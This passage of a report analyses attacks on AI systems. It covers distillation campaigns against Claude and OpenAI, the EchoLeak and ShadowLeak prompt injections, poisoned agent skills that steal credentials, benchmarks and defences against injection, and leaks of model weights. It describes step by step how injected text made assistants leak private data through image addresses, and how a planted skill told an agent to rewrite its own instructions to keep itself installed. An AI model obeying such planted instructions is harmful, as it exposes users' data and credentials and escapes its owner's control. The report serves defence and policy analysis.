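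CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek is thought to have used 6.4 billion tokens for one stage of training its R1 model. CNAS concludes that even a third of the total would be larger than this "by orders of magnitude", but a third would be only about 8 to 21 times as large. The exchanges were also divided very unequally among the companies. If they were all about the same length, DeepSeek's would contain between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, less than it used for that one stage, and MiniMax's would contain at least 120 billion. The figures are therefore much stronger evidence that distillation mattered to MiniMax than that it mattered to DeepSeek.

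### The September advisory and the hidden reasoning

On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok from late 2024 onward, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of their strategy.

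According to the advisory, the companies used the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, services that combine many models behind one API, and unofficial resellers known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The agencies write that the companies used these routes "to gain unauthorized access, consequently violating U.S. AI companies' terms of use". That wording covers very different kinds of conduct, including sharing a paid subscription, which breaks a contract but doesn't require getting past any barrier.

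Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning by manipulating exchanges with the models so that the reasoning appeared in readable form. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI first saw the activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, about 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious prompts. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation. OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 16,000 prompts worked.

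The operators had accounts, sent text and read the replies. OpenAI says they did not break its encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations. But they were trying to get something that OpenAI deliberately withheld from its customers, which makes this campaign different from one that collects ordinary answers.

### Denials and doubts

China's foreign ministry called the US claims unfounded. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the agency's request for comment.

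Outsiders can't check most of the accusations. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in naming the three companies and listed the kinds of evidence it had used, such as internet addresses, but did not publish the evidence. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence or reasoning for this and was unsure whether all of the activity was connected. Resellers make attribution harder, because the account belongs to the reseller and its traffic comes from many customers. A Chinese programmer who only wants Claude's help with some code may use the same service as a laboratory training a rival model.

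The advisory's details also raise questions. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, which may explain part of the mismatch, but not the dates the agencies give. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download and build on.

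Nobody has measured how much the student models gained. According to CNAS, which supports strong action, an analyst would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and has neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars that this could cost. Chinese models come closest to US ones on science and programming tests, which could be because they learned from US models or because their developers concentrated on those skills. CNAS reasons that capable companies in a fierce market would not keep paying for distillation if it were useless. That is good evidence that distillation helps, but it doesn't support the agencies' stronger claim that it is the core of Chinese development.

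Distillation is also an ordinary technique. CNAS cites Black Forest Labs, which distilled its own image generator into smaller versions, and OpenAI, which offers customers tools for distilling its models. Fudan University (2026) calls distillation a "widely accepted industry technique" that US companies have recast as theft. Other critics pointed to the accusers' own conduct. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries.

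Distillation is a legitimate technique, and the US companies' complaint depends on the fake accounts, the evaded restrictions and the lack of consent. The charge of hypocrisy is also fair and makes the companies less sympathetic, but it doesn't settle whether anyone broke into their systems.

### Finding a campaign among ordinary accounts

A distillation campaign is hard to detect from any one account. The 16 million exchanges with Claude average fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in ordinary use. OpenAI's July figures average four prompts per user. A per-account query limit, the obvious defence against copying a small classifier, would not have stopped either campaign.

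Providers therefore look for groups of coordinated accounts. CNAS sorts the evidence into what the prompts ask for, who the customer appears to be, where the traffic comes from and how it changes over time. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods. It also describes a prompt for expert data analysis that looks harmless on its own but becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full subscription allowance.

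OpenAI bans linked accounts as a group. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that it bans several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week, with a sharp rise over the summer. According to 许, Anthropic has banned some accounts within two hours of the start of an attack.

This works less well when the campaign uses several companies' systems. A customer who reaches Claude through Amazon's cloud sends the request to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with the model's developer. Honest customers value that promise, but it means Anthropic may see only the part of a campaign that comes through its own API.

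The agencies also suggest that providers subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes altering the teacher's reasoning so that it is less useful for training or carries a watermark that later shows up in the student. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) focuses on alterations that are harder to detect, a sensible aim given that the agencies say the Chinese companies already check answers for countermeasures. A watermark could help with attribution, because it gives outsiders evidence in the student model itself. The risk of spoiling answers, which a ban avoids, is that a customer whom the provider wrongly suspects would get worse work without knowing why.

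### OpenAI's November defences

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes how the company now protects hidden reasoning. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, sets out the checks on each request:

1. OpenAI trains the model to recognise and refuse attempts to get at its reasoning, using attacks that worked in the past.
2. One classifier checks the input for such attempts. Another checks the output, including the text that the model passes to outside tools, where reasoning could otherwise slip through.
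3. The API ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed.
4. Older, less protected models can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones.

OpenAI tested the defences with six AI models acting as attackers. The attackers had only the information an outside user would have, and adjusted their approach based on the replies. The table gives their average success rate.

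| What the attackers tried to get | GPT-6 Astra with its original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra with the new defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

At these rates, an attacker who made 16,000 attempts to extract earlier reasoning would succeed 8,640 times against the old system and 32 times against the new one. The two systems use different models as well as different defences, so the figures don't show how much each defence contributed. Human attackers may find approaches that the six models missed.

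OpenAI also tested whether the reasoning was worth protecting. It trained two copies of one student model on an Astra-class model's work in programming and defensive security, one with the full reasoning and the other with summaries. After some further training, and with the largest allowance of tokens for thinking, the copy trained on full reasoning scored 36.0% on a test of exploiting known software flaws, against 26.2% for the copy trained on summaries. On a second security test, it scored 38.4% against 30.6%. With a small allowance, the copy trained on summaries did better on the first test, scoring 18.0% against 13.6%. OpenAI concluded that full reasoning teaches skills that carry over from defence to attack. The results support this for students that can think at length, but they come from a single student model.

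Anthropic had described similar measures of its own in October. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that these measures cut the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99 percent.

### The cost to legitimate users

Developers often edit a conversation's history for good reasons, such as shortening an old tool result or replacing early messages with a summary. On the new OpenAI models, such an edit discards the reasoning that came after it. The model then has to reason again, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without rewriting it, or to shorten it with a tool it provides. Companies that resell direct access to the models now need OpenAI's approval in advance.

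OpenAI did not publish how often its checks block legitimate requests. Anthropic puts its own rate below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 in every million, and since September it has charged customers for blocked requests. It also says refusing distillers' business cost it meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. Providers with weaker finances may be slower to turn away paying customers.

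O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, makes a different objection, that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to supervise agents, because the reasoning often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. OpenAI already showed customers only summaries before November, so the new defences mostly block unofficial ways of seeing more. But this is still a good objection to hiding the reasoning at all. A company that lets an agent change its production systems has a stronger claim to see the agent's reasoning than someone chatting on a free account, and a provider could verify such companies and show them more.

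### What US law means by access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US law against hacking. Its broadest offence applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and obtains information as a result. The offence covers practically every computer on the internet, and a victim who has lost at least $5,000 in a year can sue. The Act does not define "authorization", but it defines exceeding authorised access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person is not entitled to obtain or alter.

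For years courts disagreed about whether people violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) if they had permission to see information but used it for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court settled the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The court ruled six to three that he had not violated the CFAA. It described the test as "gates-up-or-down": a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, or a particular part of it, and the reason for entering doesn't matter. The majority warned that the government's reading could criminalise breaking a website's terms by using a false name.

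Under this test, a real customer who trains a rival model on the answers probably doesn't violate the CFAA. The gate was up, and the customer broke a rule about how to use the answers. But in a footnote, the court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates, or whether a contract or policy can also close one.

*hiQ v. LinkedIn* shows that copying data can breach a contract even when it probably isn't hacking under the CFAA. hiQ Labs, an analytics company, copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. LinkedIn told it to stop and tried to block it. In 2022 the federal appeals court for California and other western states made a preliminary ruling that the CFAA probably doesn't apply to pages that anyone can see without logging in, because viewing them needs no authorisation. Later that year the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's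 user agreement by copying profiles and by using contractors who created fake ones. hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

### Fake accounts and regional blocks

Claude's API, unlike a public profile, requires an account, but it is unclear whether someone who gives false details to get one has accessed the API illegally. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that the CFAA may fit the campaigns better than trade-secret law does, because the companies deliberately used fraudulent credentials to get around restrictions. However, a federal judge in Washington ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that researchers who planned to create fake accounts on job sites to test for discrimination would not violate the CFAA merely by breaking the sites' terms. Those sites were open to anyone who signed up, whereas Anthropic had excluded the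 accused companies altogether.

The case against a laboratory running a distillation campaign is stronger once the provider has told it to stay out. Power Ventures ran a service that collected people's data from several social networks with their permission. Facebook blocked its IP addresses and sent it a letter demanding that it stop, but Power Ventures switched to new addresses. In 2016 the appeals court that later decided *hiQ* held that this was access without authorisation, but added that breaking a website's terms would not be enough by itself. A laboratory that opens new accounts after a provider has identified and banned it is in much the same position as Power Ventures, while one that buys from a reseller and has never heard from the provider is not.

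Someone who uses a proxy to evade a regional block bypasses a technical barrier. But Anthropic's rule against Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad is only a policy. An IP address check can block a user in Beijing, but a subsidiary in Singapore could pass it without a proxy. Whether that subsidiary violated the CFAA would depend on a question the Supreme Court left open in a footnote, whether breaching a policy is enough to make access unauthorised.

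The attempts on OpenAI's hidden reasoning fit the Act's second phrase better. Customers may talk to the model, but OpenAI encrypts the reasoning and does not entitle them to see it. A prosecutor could argue that this part of the system is off limits, and that the operators used permitted access to obtain information from it. The operators' best defence would be that, by OpenAI's own account, the model produced the text in reply to a prompt, and nobody broke the encryption or entered a database. The lack of a break-in makes the case harder to prove but does not rule it out.

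Even a provider that proved unauthorised access might not recover much. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's terms for harm as focused on technological damage, such as corrupted files. The provider could probably recover the cost of investigating the accounts, but probably not the business it lost to a cheaper rival.

### Expired domains and planted text

An offence based on access fits poorly when someone poisons a dataset by buying an expired domain, because the developer's own program fetches the image from that domain. Another part of the CFAA covers anyone who knowingly sends information or code and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation. The Act's definition of damage includes harm to the integrity of data, so a prosecutor might apply this provision to a poisoned model. The attacker would reply that the developer requested the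 file and nobody had promised what it would contain.

Text planted on Wikipedia is similar, because anyone may edit the site. A blocked editor who returns under a new name is closer to Power Ventures. Text that makes an AI assistant send out private files is harder to classify. The text's author was never allowed to read the files, but gets them through an assistant that was, as Hardy's customer reached the billing file through the compiler. A court would have to decide whether writing the text counts as accessing the computer.

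### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence by making a computer do something in order to get access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control "access of the kind in question" and no consent from anyone who does.

In 1997 an English court reached a result much like *Van Buren* when it cleared two police officers who had obtained car details from the police computer for private reasons. Two years later the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, criticised that court's reasoning in a case about an American Express employee. Her computer let her open any customer's account, but her job covered only the accounts her employer assigned to her. The Lords held that opening the others was unauthorised even though the computer allowed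 it, because permission to see one person's data does not extend to another's.

On that approach, a provider's statement that it does not accept customers from China would matter more than it might in the US, and using a proxy would suggest that the user knew they lacked consent. The Act also has no equivalent of *hiQ*'s rule for public pages, though a website owner has usually consented to people reading the pages they publish. The Act would rarely apply to these campaigns, because it generally requires that the person or the computer be in the UK, or that the person be a UK national.

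The Act fits planted material better than the CFAA does. It has a separate offence, which doesn't require access, for unauthorised acts intended to impair a program's operation or the reliability of data. The prosecution would still have to show that the owner hadn't consented to the act. In 2006 the High Court heard the case of a teenager who had sent his former employer about five million emails, and held that someone who accepts email in general does not consent to messages sent to disrupt the system. By the same reasoning, a developer who collects web pages may not have consented to pages planted to corrupt its model.

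### Bills and sanctions

None of these rulings concerned a language model. Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit when it made its accusations in February, according to Lichtenberg. Trade-secret law might also apply, but Just Security calls it a novel question whether model outputs that a company sells to the public can be trade secrets. A US appeals court ruled in 2020, though, in a dispute over insurance quotes, that copying enough public answers from a database can amount to taking the secret database behind them. Even a conviction would be hard to enforce against people in China.

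US policy has therefore moved towards sanctions, which don't depend on whether access was unauthorised under the CFAA. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 would direct the government to identify, punish and deter distillation campaigns. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously on 22 April, and the White House issued a memorandum on distillation the next day. Just Security recommends starting with the Commerce Department's export blacklist, which requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company threatens US interests. Lawfare doubts that the White House plan will frighten Chinese laboratories.

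CNAS proposes defining unauthorised access to include getting around "technical, contractual, identity-verification, or geographic controls". That definition is clear enough for a sanctions list, but in criminal law it would bring back the problem that the Supreme Court avoided in *Van Buren*, because contractual controls include every line of a provider's terms. An expert quoted by Just Security asked Congress in 2025 for new powers to criminalise distillation that violates terms of service. Such a law would be easier to justify if it named the conduct that makes these campaigns different, such as the large-scale use of false identities, and left breaches by ordinary customers to contract law.

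For the distillation campaigns the four facts are:

- Where the attacker stood: an ordinary user many times over, through accounts opened with false details or bought from resellers.
- Which permission the attack used: any customer's right to send prompts and read the answers. The July campaign also sought reasoning that OpenAI withheld from all customers.
- Whether any access rule was broken: yes, if the accusations are right, because the providers had rules on who could hold an account and where. Whether this was unauthorised access under the CFAA is unsettled. A genuine customer who trains a rival model on the answers breaks a rule about use.
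- What would have removed that access: identity checks on new accounts and resellers, and for the hidden reasoning, the protections that OpenAI added afterwards. A provider cannot stop genuine customers from saving the answers it sells them.

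## Instructions hidden in an email: the EchoLeak case

Unlike the distillation campaigns, which needed thousands of accounts, a prompt injection attacker may need no account, because somebody else's assistant reads the attacker's text. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office programs. An outsider could have taken private company data by sending one email. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

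### From the inbox to the attacker's server

To answer a question about an employee's work, Copilot searches the emails and files that the employee can open and adds relevant passages to the model's input. The attack, as Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe it, had four steps:

1. The attacker emailed someone at the target company. The message carried no malware, only text, and part of the text was instructions for Copilot.
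2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents.
3. The model followed the instructions in the email. It put sensitive details from its input into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The program displaying the answer tried to load the image. The request went to the attacker's server, and the address contained the private details.

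Security researchers call this a zero-click attack, because the employee only had to use Copilot as usual. The only visible sign would have been something like a broken image. Aim found a way around Microsoft's classifier that looked for injected instructions, its filter that removed outside links from answers, and its rule that blocked images from unapproved sites.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection taking data from an AI product in real use, which is true only in a narrow sense. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, describes it as an extended version of attacks that had already appeared in a dozen products, including Copilot itself. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 that also began with an email and ended with private data in a web address, but the employee had to click a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024.

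A related attack, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email made the agent search the inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and browsers might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and there is no evidence that anyone used it against real victims.

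### Severity, repair and victims

Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, rated it 7.5, or high. GCVE (2025), a public copy of the official record, gives the parts of both scores. Both ratings describe an easy attack over a network that needs no privileges and no action by a user, which gives an exploitability score of 3.9. They differ on impact:

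Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) = 9.29, rounded up to 9.3

NVD: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Microsoft's impact score is higher partly because Microsoft counted a small effect on data integrity. Microsoft also judged that the flaw in Copilot exposed something outside Copilot's security boundary, and the scoring formula multiplies the total by 1.08 in such cases. Microsoft's judgement fits the attack better, since the files belonged to a company that had never given the email's sender permission to read them.

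Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft began repairs in the spring and finished in May by changing its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies made the flaw public on 11 June. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and three days later CISA also recorded its exploitation as "none". No customer has publicly reported a loss, but a victim would have been unlikely to notice one, so the evidence that nobody exploited the flaw comes mostly from Microsoft's own records.

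### Why the attacker needs no account

In this threat model, only the company's employees could log in to Copilot or ask it questions. The attacker could still email an employee, and Copilot could read whatever that employee could read. Copilot was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it used the employee's permissions on the attacker's behalf.

Copilot's standing instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved passages reach the model as one run of text, from which it calculates the probability of each possible next token:

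p(next token | standing instructions, question, retrieved text)

The model processes the attacker's words in the same way as the employee's. Developers put markers between the parts of the input and train the model to treat those parts differently. But the markers are tokens too, and their effect depends on what the model has learned.

Willison attributes the danger to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three, and could send data out through an image. The test is useful because a company can apply it before anyone has found a particular flaw, by asking which of the three its assistant could do without.

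### Where the idea came from

By 2022 researchers knew that users could type instructions that overrode a chatbot's own, but this mostly let people misuse a system they were already entitled to use. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could reach other people's systems by putting the instructions where a model would later retrieve them. They called this indirect prompt injection.

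They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools, and on test applications built on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and they found that text invisible to the user could control its answers. They compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code, which explains why the attack needs so little skill. The attacker doesn't have to know the model's weights or calculate a gradient, and may only have to state a goal.

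Greshake and colleagues also described assistants that would read emails containing instructions and follow them by looking up personal data and sending messages. They warned that an assistant able to read and send email could spread an injection from inbox to inbox, like a computer worm. Two years later, EchoLeak carried out the data theft on their list. Copilot could not send emails by itself, so the attack needed the image to get the data out.

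### Success rates against recent models

Developers now measure how often injections work. Gray Swan, a security company that runs public attack contests, asked 464 people to attack 13 leading models in 41 situations, such as managing email or shopping. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. Of more than 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded, and every model failed at least once.

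Gray Swan later built a fixed benchmark from such contests, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked across several models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives two Anthropic models' results on this benchmark. VentureBeat reports on an earlier Anthropic test of an agent that operated a computer through its screen. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers OpenAI's tests.

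| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 13 models | Gray Swan's public contest | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, without safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 5.5% within 15 attempts |
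| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | Instructions hidden in outside content | 2.94% to 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions typed into the chat | about 0.05% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's results are a reason to test injection through email separately from typed attacks. The model failed 3.77% of the time against hidden instructions, about 75 times its failure rate against typed ones, though the two sets of attacks were different.

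Repeated attempts raised the success rate against Opus 4.6 from 17.8% for one try to 78.6% for 200. If each try had an independent 17.8% chance, ten tries would succeed at least once 86% of the time, since 1 − 0.822¹⁰ = 0.86. Attacks must therefore have almost always failed on some tasks and succeeded quickly on others. Success also depended on the type of task, since all 200 attempts against the same model failed in a restricted coding environment.

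Anthropic's newer models do much better. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes the model as Anthropic's most robust yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. A score of zero in 129 scenarios is impressive, but it would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2% even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks. Real attackers also choose their targets and can reuse whatever works. Anthropic notes that a single email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it. An email that worked 3% of the time would succeed about 30 times if a thousand assistants read it.

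### Skills and plug-ins

An outsider's email can reach an assistant without the user choosing it, but people also install instructions on purpose. An agent skill is a folder of instructions for a particular job, usually with a plain-language description and sometimes with scripts. Plug-ins connect an agent to other services and come with descriptions that the model reads. Both are third-party code, like the packages in the LiteLLM attacks, but some of their instructions are written in prose.

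In August 2026 Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reported a campaign on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. On 2 July an attacker copied Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with a similar name. The copied skills appeared on the registry three days later and were harmless at first. On 11 July, once people had started installing them, the attacker added malicious instructions.

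The main skill files still described legitimate work. The harmful instructions were in a setup guide that the agent would open only if it needed to install Paperclip. The guide presented its method as the only supported one and had the agent download and run a program. The program searched more than 100 locations for passwords, cloud logins and other credentials, then sent them to the attacker. Skills often split their instructions across several files so that an agent reads only what it needs. Here, the split also kept the download command out of the file a cautious user would check first.

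By 2 August the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs across this family of skills. One person could account for several installs, so nobody knows how many victims there were. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but copies may remain on users' machines.

The same attacker also put two malicious packages on PyPI. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the poisoned skills stayed up for three weeks. The skills may have lasted longer partly because malware scanners look for harmful code. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found that many malicious skills rely on injected prose, which such scanners often miss. The problem predates August. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a finding that about 17% of the skills examined in the first weeks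 of the agent platform OpenClaw were malicious.

Unit 42 explains that a skill has the same authority as the agent itself. If the agent can open a command line and is logged in to the company's cloud, the skill's author can use both without exploiting a software bug. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes a skill with instructions for the agent to change its own standing instructions, so that it would reinstall the skill if the user deleted it. The article notes that Zenity sells security for agents, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, though Vercel and GitHub acted on its findings.

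A skill is harder to defend against than an email in one respect. A developer can train an assistant not to obey a stranger's email, because it has no reason to, but users install a skill so that the agent will follow it. Pinning the skill to a reviewed version by its hash would have protected people who installed the clean copy before 11 July. Everyone else would have needed a reviewer who read the setup guide too, or a test run on an isolated machine with no real credentials.

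### Training models to ignore injected text

Attack success rates for commercial models don't show how much of the improvement came from training or how much the training reduced usefulness, because many other things change between versions. Research models give a cleaner comparison. SecAlign, a 2024 method from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and Meta, trains models on inputs that contain an injected instruction. Each input has two answers, one that does what the user asked and one that obeys the injection, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second. This brought the success rates of various attacks below 10%, and the models remained about as useful as before.

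Developers can also add filters. Anthropic has probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and its coding agent has a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack must get past both. Meta's LlamaFirewall similarly combines a classifier for injected text with a second model that checks whether the agent is still doing what the user wanted. On AgentDojo, a public test with 97 tasks, LlamaFirewall cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%, VentureBeat reports. The share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 47.7% to 42.7%, according to Meta's paper.

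These gains are worth having, since training places little burden on the user, but they come from attacks that were already known. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their methods to each one. Their attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. That December, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Copilot's classifier was a defence of this type, and Aim needed to find only one wording that it missed.

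### Limiting what an assistant can do

The other approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow the attacker's instructions and to restrict what can happen next. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside emails separate from a company's internal documents. Microsoft reportedly added options for limiting Copilot's use of external messages, though its answers may then leave out something relevant. Putting labels around outside text and telling the model to ignore commands inside them is a weaker defense, because it depends on the model following that instruction.

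Blocking the routes by which data can leave can be less disruptive. Amazon fixed a similar leak in its Q assistant by no longer turning web addresses into clickable links, which is slightly less convenient for users. If Copilot had been unable to load anything from outside, the employee would still have got a strange answer, but the attacker would have got no data. This defense helps less with agents that browse or send email, because those tasks require outside connections.

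CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, addresses such agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the latest budget to the person named in some meeting notes:

1. A planning model sees the request but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, gets the address, finds the budget and sends it.
2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the address.
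3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before sending the email, the software checks those labels against the owner's rules. If an outsider could have written the address, it can refuse or ask the user.

Text in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads it. The text can still supply a false address, so the labels are necessary too. In CaMeL, these labels are called capabilities, like the tokens that Hardy preferred.

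On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees, while an agent without the defence completed 84%. It also used nearly three times as many tokens. It does worst when the right next step depends on what a document contains, because the planning model can't read it. CaMeL also can't verify that a document is truthful, so an attacker could still corrupt a summary. It would have stopped EchoLeak only if its designers had treated displaying an image as an action that needs a check.

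| Defence | Published gain in safety | Published loss in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| SecAlign (training) | Various attacks below 10% | Little or none |
| LlamaFirewall (filters) | Successful attacks down from 17.6% to 1.75% | Tasks completed down from 47.7% to 42.7% |
| CaMeL (restricted design) | Rules out actions that break the owner's rules, even if a model obeys the attacker | Tasks completed down from 84% to 77%, and nearly three times the tokens |

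The rows used different models, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, CaMeL's agent lost about 8% of the tasks it could otherwise do and LlamaFirewall's about 10%, so a firm limit need not lose more tasks than a filter. For an assistant that reads strangers' emails and can also open confidential files, the limit should come first, because one successful attack is enough to leak the data. Training then reduces how often the limit has to block an attack. The owner still has to write sensible rules, and if the software requests approval too often, users will approve everything, as they do with phone permissions.

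For EchoLeak the four facts are:

- Where the attacker stood: a public contributor, who only had to send an email.
- Which permission the attack used: the employee's right to read company emails and files, which Copilot exercised on the employee's behalf.
- Whether any access rule was broken: none when the attacker sent the email or Copilot opened the files. Sending their contents to an outsider was an unauthorised release, and the attack got past Microsoft's filters to do it.
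- What would have removed that access: keeping outside emails out of answers that draw on private files. Blocking every outside address in Copilot's answers would have left the access in place but closed the way out.

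## Copying the weights: insiders, leaks, intruders and side channels

To copy a model's weights, an attacker usually has to read the weight files, which only a few people are allowed to do, so this is the clearest case of an attack that needs privileged access. In EchoLeak, by contrast, an attacker could use an employee's permissions by sending an email. Someone with the weight files has the whole model and can run it without the owner's monitoring, whereas customers sending queries have recovered only a small part of a large language model.

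### Leaks by people who had the files

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. According to Fortune (2023), the company gave the weights only to approved researchers and government organisations, but in early March someone posted them on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could then download them. The leaker was probably an approved recipient or someone who got the files from one.

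The next well-known leak involved Mistral, a French AI company. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. People who tried it found that it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old Mistral model. VentureBeat reports that he left a comment suggesting that the poster consider crediting Mistral, but didn't demand the model's removal.

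The leaked file carried a watermark, which can help an owner recognise a copy but doesn't stop anyone from running it. It was also quantised, meaning that each weight used fewer bits, to make the model smaller. The model still performed well, so an attacker may not need to take the full-size files.

Neither leak required a break-in, because Meta and Mistral had already sent the weights to other organisations and were relying on those organisations' staff to keep them private.

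### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, also had legitimate access to what he took, but he took confidential documents rather than weights. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes more than 2,000 pages about the hardware and software used to train and run large models. They covered Google's own chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

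Ding uploaded the documents from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told investors that he could adapt Google's designs to build his own AI supercomputer. In December 2023 he downloaded the documents to his own computer, and he resigned within two weeks.

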